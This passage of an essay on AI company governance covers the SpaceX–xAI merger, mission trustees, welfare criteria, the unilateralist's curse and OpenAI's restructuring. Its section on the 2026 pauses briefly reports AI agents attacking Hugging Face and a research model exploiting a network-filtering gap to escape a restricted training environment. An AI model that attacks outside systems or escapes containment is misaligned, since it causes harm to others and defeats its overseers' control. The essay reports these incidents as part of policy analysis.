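Musk's control has let him pursue expensive plans that other owners might have stopped. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that the combined company lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and $4.27 billion in the first three months of 2026. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month. Investors knew about the losses and Musk's control when they bought more than $85 billion of shares. One told Bloomberg, "You have to believe in Elon", but also admitted being willing to overpay just to be part of it.

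The merger with xAI is harder to defend as a matter of vision alone. Musk may sincerely believe that rockets and AI belong in one company, and Goshen and Hamdani would leave that decision to him. But he had a stake in both businesses, so its terms could move money between him and the other investors. Goshen and Hamdani would want a court to examine those terms. Wang reports for Reuters that SpaceX's filing forces some shareholder disputes into arbitration and restricts where investors can bring claims. Investors in SpaceX have therefore given Musk the control that Goshen and Hamdani recommend while accepting less of the legal protection meant to come with it.

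## What changes when a wrong decision would harm outsiders?

Van den Steen recommends that one person hold both the control and the income of a project, and SpaceX comes fairly close to this. OpenAI and Anthropic instead give decisive power over their boards to mission guardians, whose members should have little or no personal stake in the profits. Control separated from income has no value in Van den Steen's model, but the model leaves out harm to people who own no part of the company, which is where the case for a mission guardian starts.

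### The argument for separating control from income

The argument has three premises:

1. Owners neglect harm to outsiders.
2. People without a financial stake will take that harm into account.
3. Their beliefs about the harm are at least as good as the owners' beliefs.

Owners have a reason to neglect outsiders, because they receive the profit while outsiders suffer most of the harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes an earlier description of extinction risks as "market failures", in which nobody who pays to reduce the risk benefits from doing so. Owners would also die in an extinction, so they have some reason to be careful. In the earlier example, releasing the model earned 100 and risked a harm of 1,000, so the break-even risk was 10%. If the owners suffered a fifth of the harm, they would release the model at any risk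 below 50%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds the same problem in a model of two rivals racing to build advanced AI. Each counts the damage to itself but not the equal damage to the other, so both deploy too early.

Trustees who own no shares have one less reason to ignore outsiders, but they may still be too lazy to think hard about them. They may also care mainly about their reputations, and a trustee who expects blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful product will refuse almost everything. The second premise therefore depends on who the trustees are and what duties they have, as well as on what they own.

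The premise about beliefs is the weakest. Suppose a trustee counts every gain and loss impartially, and would withhold the model if they put the risk at 20% but release it if they put the risk at 2%. If the true risk is 5%, withholding the model forgoes an expected gain of 50. If it is 15%, releasing the model causes an expected loss of 50. Removing the trustee's financial stake removes the conflict of interest, but the outcome now depends on what the trustee believes about the risk.

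Trustees get little feedback on their beliefs about a model's risks. Investors who misjudge ordinary products lose money and eventually influence, but a trustee who misjudges a model loses nothing. If the model is never released, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. A release that goes well is only weak evidence that the model was safe, since a release with a 15% chance of causing harm would usually go well too. The trustee may also know less about the model than the people who built it.

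The accuracy a trustee needs depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 90% of Plover's models carry a 5% risk and the rest carry a 15% risk. Owners who ignore outsiders release everything, which is worth an average of 40 per model to everyone together. A trustee who judges 80% of the models correctly produces only 35, because the value lost by blocking good models is greater than the harm avoided by blocking bad ones.

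| Plover's models | Average value if owners release everything | Accuracy the trustee needs to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% have a 5% risk, 10% have a 15% risk | 40 | Above 90% |
| 50% have a 5% risk, 50% have a 15% risk | 0 | Above 50% |
| 90% have a 5% risk, 10% have a 55% risk | 0 | Above 50% |

If dangerous models are common, or rare but very dangerous, a trustee who does slightly better than a coin toss is better than owners who release everything. If they are rare and only moderately dangerous, even a fairly good trustee is worse than those owners. So people who disagree about the danger of AI will disagree about whether to separate control from income.

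### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Instead of appointing a trustee, a company could let the interested parties bargain and accept any deal they all prefer. Economists usually approve of such deals under the Pareto principle, by which society must prefer whatever all its members prefer. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that people can prefer the same thing for reasons that contradict each other.

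In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbor, and an international organization has offered to pay for it. One group expects an influx of foreign goods and people to end a backward way of life. The other thinks the country is too small to attract much attention, so the bridge will add a little convenience and leave a valuable way of life intact. Mongin argues that the residents' agreement gives the organization no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse. His argument doesn't require anyone to be irrational. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives a grimmer example, in which two countries agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

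A company's board can also agree on a decision for conflicting reasons. One of Plover's directors might vote for an early release because the model seems harmless and profitable. Another might think the model is dangerous but vote for the release in the hope that a small accident now will bring strict regulation before a larger one. The public could learn very little from the unanimous vote about whether the release was wise.

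*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that rules out some of these agreements. It compares swapping an apple for a banana with betting on the price of oil. The people swapping fruit have different tastes, which cannot be wrong. In the bet, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. Both expect to gain, but their estimates cannot both be right.

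Under the no-betting criterion, a deal is an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and there is at least one belief that, if they all shared it, would still lead them all to prefer it. The oil bet fails because any belief that favors Ann's side is unfavorable to Bill's.

A start-up deal can pass even when the parties disagree. In another of the paper's examples, a founder thinks her company has a 90% chance of earning $10 million but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is 30% and puts in $1 million for half the profit. The investor would expect to gain at any probability above about 17%, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, and both could accept it if they shared either the founder's belief or the investor's.

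The no-betting criterion separates two kinds of trade in income and control between Mara, Plover's cautious founder, and her investor. When Mara already had control, she could buy the investor's half of the income for a price such as 25. That half pays 50 if waiting is right, so she gains only if waiting has more than a 50% chance of being right, and the investor gains only if it has less, which makes the sale a bet on her judgment. But when the investor started with all the income and control and Mara bought both for 75, the sale also changed the decision from releasing to waiting. Both would gain if they agreed that waiting had, say, an 80% chance of being right. So some of the trades that bring income and control together in Van den Steen's theory are only bets, while others could improve the decision.

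Neither trade passes automatically once outsiders could be hurt, because the criterion covers everyone the trade affects. Outsiders who get no share of the benefits can only lose from a release, so they will never prefer it. Refusing to release does not pass either, because the owners lose the profit. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the criterion may also be too narrow for people who do not think in exact probabilities. Many people surely do not think about advanced AI in exact probabilities.

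### Testing a decision against every belief

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, ask whether a decision would be good or bad under every reasonable belief, rather than whether the parties agree.

Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on whether a pillow was filled with natural down. Joe thought the chance was 90%, and Bob thought it was 10%. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, but the $100 would only move between them, so together they were certain to lose $50. Brunnermeier and colleagues can therefore condemn the bet without knowing who is right. The no-betting criterion does not count the bet as an improvement, but does not rank it below leaving the pillow alone either, because both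 men wanted to bet.

In the simpler version of this *belief-neutral* criterion, a planner adds up everyone's expected gains and losses under each person's belief and under every weighted average of those beliefs. If one option has the higher total every time, it is better. Otherwise the planner cannot rank the options.

Plover's release falls into the second group. Reasonable beliefs range from the developer's 2% to the critic's 20%, and the break-even point is 10%, so the criterion doesn't determine whether the release should go ahead.

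The criterion would give an answer if the harm were small or large enough. If the harm were below 500, releasing would be better under every belief in the range, and if it were above 5,000, refusing would be. The criterion therefore does not help with the decisions in which the choice of decision maker matters, because it gives an answer only when both sides would do the same thing, provided they count the same harm.

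Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a similar case. If Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public, the bet is worth making under Bob's belief but not under Joe's. They advise the planner to avoid intervening in such cases. That seems sensible for a bet about a pillow, but for an AI release it would leave the decision with whoever already controls the company. A different starting rule, such as a ban on releasing models without permission, would lead to the opposite result.

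The criterion also may not suit honest disagreement. It assumes the planner knows that some people's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, and its inventors deliberately set aside differing priors. Someone who thinks the developer and the critic are both reasoning well has less reason to overrule either.

A country deciding whether to use nuclear power, or a board deciding about a release, needs an answer even when people disagree, so "no verdict" is not enough. Gilboa and colleagues describe earlier work showing that, for such collective decisions, a restricted form of the Pareto principle leads to averaging people's probabilities as well as their values. With equal weights, the average of 2% and 20% is 11%, and Plover should refuse. If the developer's belief gets twice the weight of the critic's, the average is 8%, and Plover should release. Somebody still has to choose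 the weights, and in this case that choice determines the decision.

### Why control reaches the confident

Markets and careers also tend to give more weight to confident beliefs. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) explains part of the reason. When people with differing priors choose the plan that seems most likely to succeed, they are more likely to pick one whose chances they have overestimated than one they have underestimated. They end up too optimistic about their own plans even if they reason perfectly. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers showed this overoptimism. Unlike wishful thinking, the error exists before people choose.

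The same thing happens when people compete for control. Suppose five people want to buy Plover, which is really worth 50 to each of them. Their estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20. The highest estimate will average about 73, and whoever made it will probably win. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse.

Control of an AI developer should tend to end up with optimists. People who think the business is hopeless or too dangerous do not found such companies, seldom join them, and sell any shares they own. Founders also look for investors who share their views. This can happen even if no one involved is greedy. Neither of the two works on overoptimism covers AI developers, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

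One advantage of giving trustees control is that they do not bid for their seats. But somebody has to pick them, and they have to accept the job. People who worry a lot about AI are probably more willing to spend time guarding against it, just as they were more likely to attend the Harvard event on AI risk. A board of trustees could therefore be as unrepresentative as the executives it oversees, but err in the opposite direction.

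### The unilateralist's curse

Optimists who control only one company can also decide for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, and their estimates of the action's value are right on average. If each acts on their own estimate, the action will still be taken too often, because the most optimistic member's approval is enough.

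One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, the action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate equals *V* plus a random error with probability distribution *F*. If *V* is negative, the chance that one person wrongly thinks it is positive is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If *N* people make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, that chance is about 16% for one person and about 50% for four.

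Suppose five frontier AI developers are each deciding whether to release a similar model that is too dangerous to release. Each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its model safe to release. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 67%.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone releases the dangerous model |
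|---|---|
| Five developers decide separately | 67% |
| One of the five never makes this mistake | 59% |
| All five halve their chance of a mistake to 10% | 41% |
| Nobody releases unless at least three of the five approve | 6% |

Even a perfect mission guardian at one developer reduces the danger only slightly if the other four don't change. A modest improvement at every developer does more, and a binding vote does far more than either. These figures somewhat exaggerate the curse, because developers use similar methods, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors overlap. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be 20% with or without a vote.

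Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards. They can also require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it, because their own estimate matters only if nobody else is more optimistic. In one version of the model, people who cannot communicate should act only if their estimate exceeds zero by 0.54 standard deviations when there are two people, and by one standard deviation when there are four. They can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research.

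A vote limited to developers able to release an AI model would be biased, because someone who thought advanced AI too dangerous may have declined to build it and so would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but do not settle it. They also leave open whether the millions of people affected should have a say, and whether to include a party that plans to ignore the result if it loses.

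### Caution has victims too

A refusal can also harm outsiders. Critch and Krueger write almost entirely about AI's dangers, but they also list possible benefits, including less poverty, automated medical research and faster development of clean energy. AI might also help prevent other catastrophes.

Suppose Plover's model would bring patients and other outsiders benefits worth 200, on top of the company's profit of 100. The break-even risk then rises from 10% to 30%, and even the critic, who puts the risk at 20%, should favor a release. Owners who ignore outsiders will also neglect these benefits, and may never build a tool that would help the sick but earn little. A mission guardian whose only task was to prevent harm would not correct this neglect. Delay, however, sacrifices fewer of these benefits than outright refusal. Plover could hold the model back for a year and still deliver most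 of them later, whereas extinction would end them all.

Vetoes can go wrong for the same reason as unilateral action, because one mistaken party can decide the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can block most resolutions. If a release needs the approval of three bodies, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a good model, they will block 49% of good models. If each also has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a bad model, fewer than 1% of bad models will get past all three. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile again depends on how common bad models are and how much harm they would do.

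History gives some support for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons, so the unilateralist’s curse happened to push them closer to the right balance. The historical record is also less reassuring for AI than for most inventions, because it can't include catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them.

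### Rivals may act anyway

A trustee who refuses a release may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar model the next month. Tan argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe does not restrain two rivals once a race has begun. Each compares moving first with moving second, and because both would suffer the catastrophe whichever of them caused it, the loss cancels out. That leaves only the prize for winning, so they may deploy even when they expect a loss overall. In this model, smaller disasters do not slow the race either, because the winner still takes everything.

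Tan proposes two remedies. The first is liability that falls only on whoever deploys. This liability no longer cancels out, and in the two-player model it closes the gap when it reaches twice the loss each player would suffer. The second is sharing the prize with the loser, which makes coming second less frightening. Tan argues that liability would deter developers even from risking extinction, after which nobody could collect, because a developer cannot tell in advance how large a disaster would be. That seems too optimistic about developers who sincerely believe the risk is near zero.

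The cancellation also depends on strong assumptions, mainly that the loser gets nothing and that waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from losing control of the AI can exceed the value of winning, in which case self-interest can lead them to a moratorium. Tan objects that an earlier model with a similar result describes players who have not yet started racing.

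An impartial trustee does not always have a reason to release a model first, even if a rival will probably release one. Suppose that Plover's model carries a 20% risk, and releasing it is worth −100 to everyone together. If Plover waits, there is an 80% chance that a rival releases an equally risky model and earns the same profit, so waiting is worth −80. Waiting is still better, but by 20 rather than the 100 it would be with no rival. If the rival's model carried a 30% risk, waiting would be worth −160, and Plover should release first, but only if doing so kept the rival's model off the market. Otherwise, Plover's release would only add to the danger.

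The decision therefore depends on what the trustee believes about the rival, and such beliefs can be badly wrong even when nobody stands to profit from them. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told fellow physicists. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

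## How has OpenAI divided profit and control?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, so it had no shareholders and no profits to divide. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, gave it the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders expected donations to pay for the research, and Musk gave $38 million.

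The cost of computing ended that plan. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the language model GPT-3 (2020) required over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 (2018). By 2018 the board had recognized that computing costs threatened the mission.

The founders also fell out over who would own and run a for-profit company. At a trial in 2026, Musk testified that he left after his co-founders decided to start one and would not give him a fair share. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control and stopped funding the venture when they refused, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

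In March 2019 the nonprofit created a *capped-profit company*, in which each investor's return is limited to a fixed multiple of the sum invested and any excess goes to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) published some of the terms, under which the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

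### How the cap worked

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In an example TechCrunch used at the time, someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

Under the cap on investors' returns, the nonprofit would have control but little of the income if OpenAI did moderately well, and most of the income too if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Control and income would therefore be held together, as they should be under Van den Steen's theory, only if OpenAI became very powerful.

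The hundredfold cap applied only to the first round, whose investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, then an OpenAI director. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not among them and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later ones to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online note, quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors.

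The same note cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a tenfold cap would become 62-fold after ten years, and would limit an investor's gains only if the investment had grown by more than that.

### The cap as a trade between different beliefs

Suppose returns above one investor's cap would be worth $1 billion if they arrived. An investor who gives them a 0.1% chance values them at $1 million, while a nonprofit that gives them a 5% chance values them at $50 million. Both expect to gain if the investor sells them to the nonprofit at any price in between. Instead of cash, the nonprofit can offer the investor slightly better terms below the cap.

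The trade stops working when investors become more optimistic:

| Investor's estimate of the chance | Value to the investor | Value to a nonprofit that says 5% | Gain they expect between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $50 million | $49 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $50 million | None |
| 10% | $100 million | $50 million | A loss of $50 million |

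At 10%, the investor wants $100 million for giving up returns that the nonprofit values at $50 million. If the nonprofit insists on a cap, it must give investors a larger share of ordinary profits or raise less money, while a rival without a cap does neither. This problem affects only new money, which OpenAI constantly needed. The early investors had already sold their chance of extreme returns when it looked nearly worthless.

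Those extreme returns became plausible. An investor who buys into a company worth $3 billion makes a hundredfold return once it is worth $300 billion, ignoring any shares issued in between. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

If both sides cared only about money, the cap would be a bet, and it would fail the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues because there is no single probability at which both would gain. One better reason for a cap is that a charity might do more good with each dollar if one company had become immensely rich. If the nonprofit valued such dollars at three times their face value, both sides could gain even if they agreed that the chance of that outcome was 1%.

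A cap can also reduce a conflict of interest. Suppose a careful plan would earn an investor $90 million for certain, while a reckless one has a 20% chance of earning $1 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $200 million to the investor. With a cap of $100 million, it is worth only $20 million, so the investor prefers the careful plan.

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law review article, Weiss emphasizes the opposite danger, that capped investors have little reason to give up money now for larger gains later, as safety work often requires. If rushing would earn an investor $100 million and two years of extra testing would earn $300 million, an investor capped at $100 million gains nothing by waiting. Weiss also doubts that caps restrain large technology companies, which often invest to get early access to technology or to sell their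 own products. For instance, Microsoft supplies OpenAI with supercomputers, and a cap on its shares would not limit what it earned from that business.

### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business. The nonprofit would lose control of the business and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ordinary shares would still replace the capped ones.

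Altman explained the decision in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published. The cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", he wrote, but not when there were many great AGI companies. OpenAI also needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, and might eventually need trillions.

Competition makes a profit cap less useful to the public, but does not by itself explain why OpenAI needed to remove its cap. A single dominant company could earn almost unlimited profits, and a cap would send most of them to the public. Several competing companies would push prices down, so returns might never reach the cap and investors would lose little by accepting it. The later, single-digit caps may explain the removal, since a successful company could reach those even in a competitive market.

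OpenAI's letter to California gives a more practical reason. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it did not offer traditional, easily understood shares, and those who did invest did so on the condition that OpenAI change its structure soon. OpenAI's rivals did not have this problem, and for 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion and Google $75 billion.

These investors had no vote over the nonprofit, yet they got it to give up the cap, so they had real control without formal control. Weiss warns that even guardians who share the public's interests may give in to investors if the company would otherwise fail. The directors may also have sincerely believed that a better-funded OpenAI would serve the mission, which would have led them to the same vote.

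Critics object that OpenAI had promised these profits to the public. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, says the public is worse off without them unless the nonprofit received something of equal value. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because OpenAI has not disclosed the final caps.

### What the nonprofit received

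OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These stakes are as of the closing, and any new shares will dilute them.

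The Foundation had exchanged a claim on extreme profits for a share of all profits. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees receive $1 trillion in total, a figure invented for the example:

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
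| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement pays the Foundation more unless OpenAI's total payout exceeds the caps by more than about a third. The old arrangement would have paid far more above that level, so the exchange is bad for the Foundation if AGI makes OpenAI extraordinarily wealthy rather than an ordinary large company. The table omits the nonprofit's capped stake, which 2023 press reports put at about 2%.

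It also leaves out a warrant, which entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A rise that large would make the company worth over $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation's existing shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to OpenAI shares $26.8 billion. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) promised that the Foundation would eventually spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

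Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favoring speed over caution. A delay of a few months should hardly affect a share price 15 years away, so this incentive seems weak for any single release. It is stronger for decisions that would permanently limit OpenAI's growth. The Foundation's 26% stake creates a similar incentive. The directors cannot keep the money, but a director who wants to fund medical research has an unselfish reason to want OpenAI's shares to rise.

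### Control through the Class N shares

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Class N resembles the class T share that Plover gave its trustee. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, sets out most of the powers of the Class N shares, and critics and trial documents supply other details.

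| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation alone |
| Removing the company's directors | The Foundation, or shareholders by a two-thirds vote |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees |
| Halting a release for safety reasons | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Changing the mission or selling the company | The company, with the Foundation's written approval |

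Only the Foundation can decide to give up its Class N shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. It would then have control without any income from that stake.

However, selling its shares to investors who opposed it would weaken the Foundation by making it much easier to remove a director. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26%, its opponents need about 90% of the other votes, including Microsoft's, because everyone else together holds only 47%.

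Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement. The shareholders' power is therefore weaker than an *investor override*, a rule that lets a large enough majority of shareholders remove a mission guardian or change its powers.

The restructuring also made the chief executive harder to dismiss. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could previously dismiss the chief executive, but the company's new bylaws require two-thirds of its non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by a law professor who testified for Musk. Nine people, including Altman, sit on both boards. If they make up the whole company board, Altman could keep his job with the support of three of the other eight. A majority of the Foundation's board could still get around this rule by first replacing the company's directors.

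### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI is a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California, so both states' attorneys general reviewed its restructuring. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes over a year of negotiations. Both states then agreed not to object, on several conditions.

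The most unusual condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. On everything else they have the ordinary duty of public benefit corporation directors to balance several interests. Under the capped-profit structure, directors had to put the mission first in every decision, and Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that they would lose this duty. The attorneys general restored it for safety and security but not for other matters, such as lobbying, where profit and the mission might also conflict.

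This rule addresses conflicts of interest but not disagreements between directors who are both trying to serve the mission. One might approve a release because they put its risk at 2%, while the other might oppose it because they put the risk at 20%. The first could cite OpenAI's Charter, which states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society.

Other conditions give the states information and advance notice. OpenAI must tell California at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a sale of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year, which Delaware law alone would not require. OpenAI and California can end their agreement only by mutual consent, and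 a San Francisco court would settle disputes about it.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). The committee now belongs to the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives it what the California agreement calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

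The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board. He can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The committee's exact authority depends on a September 2024 board resolution that was not public when Not For Private Gain reviewed the restructuring. The group also doubted that a few part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees, and asked the Foundation to give the directors full-time staff. Weiss calls this kind of problem one of competence rather than conflict.

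In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano is a well-known alignment researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He had said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on a path to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). His appointment brought expertise and disagreement to the committee, but he has only one vote, and the other directors, who chose him, could have chosen someone less worried.

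### Two boards with mostly the same people

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. The attorneys general had required a second Foundation-only director within a year. OpenAI originally planned for an existing director to leave the company's board, but it added Christiano instead. It had also added two finance executives to both boards in July, so the overlap hardly shrank.

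If the same people both run the company and supervise it, they are unlikely to overrule themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. That goes slightly too far, because the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although it reinstated him within days.

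OpenAI replies that the nonprofit's control is real. It told California that the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. It also told the state that most of the nonprofit's directors were independent and that Microsoft had no seat on its board. OpenAI defends the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its models than a separate board would. The California agreement requires the shared directors to take yearly training on their duties to each board.

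The overlap does not by itself show that the directors have a conflict of interest, since someone can sit on both boards without profiting from their decisions. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges more specific conflicts from outside investments, citing trial evidence that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. It puts Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at over $2 billion. Directors with such investments could gain from OpenAI's growth without owning any of its shares, and a profit cap would not have prevented that.

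### The pauses of 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of the new structure. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would slow its development of new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the attack and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities in OpenAI's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some training and moved resources to safety.

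On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026) and resumed on October 1.

It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered these pauses, advised on them or only heard about them. Its best-documented power is to halt a model's release, but both pauses concerned training. Its approval right over safety may also cover training, depending on the terms of the unpublished resolution.

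The pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety. They reveal little about the Foundation's control, because no public dispute preceded them. If the executives wanted to pause anyway, a company with an ordinary board might have done the same. A real test of that control would be a case in which the committee stopped executives who wanted to continue.

*OpenAI Report Card* notes that shortly before the attack, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks from its models. That decision is more troubling for the Foundation. The committee may have misjudged the risk if it approved the decision, and its oversight was too narrow if it never considered it.

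### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed that they had taken a charity's assets to build a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

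On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk's lawyer plans to appeal.

Whether Musk sued in time depended partly on the profit cap. He argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the caps. OpenAI argued that he should have sued earlier, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. OpenAI documents from May 2025 describe the capped-profit structure as still in place, so any change the 2023 deal made to the caps did not formally abolish them.

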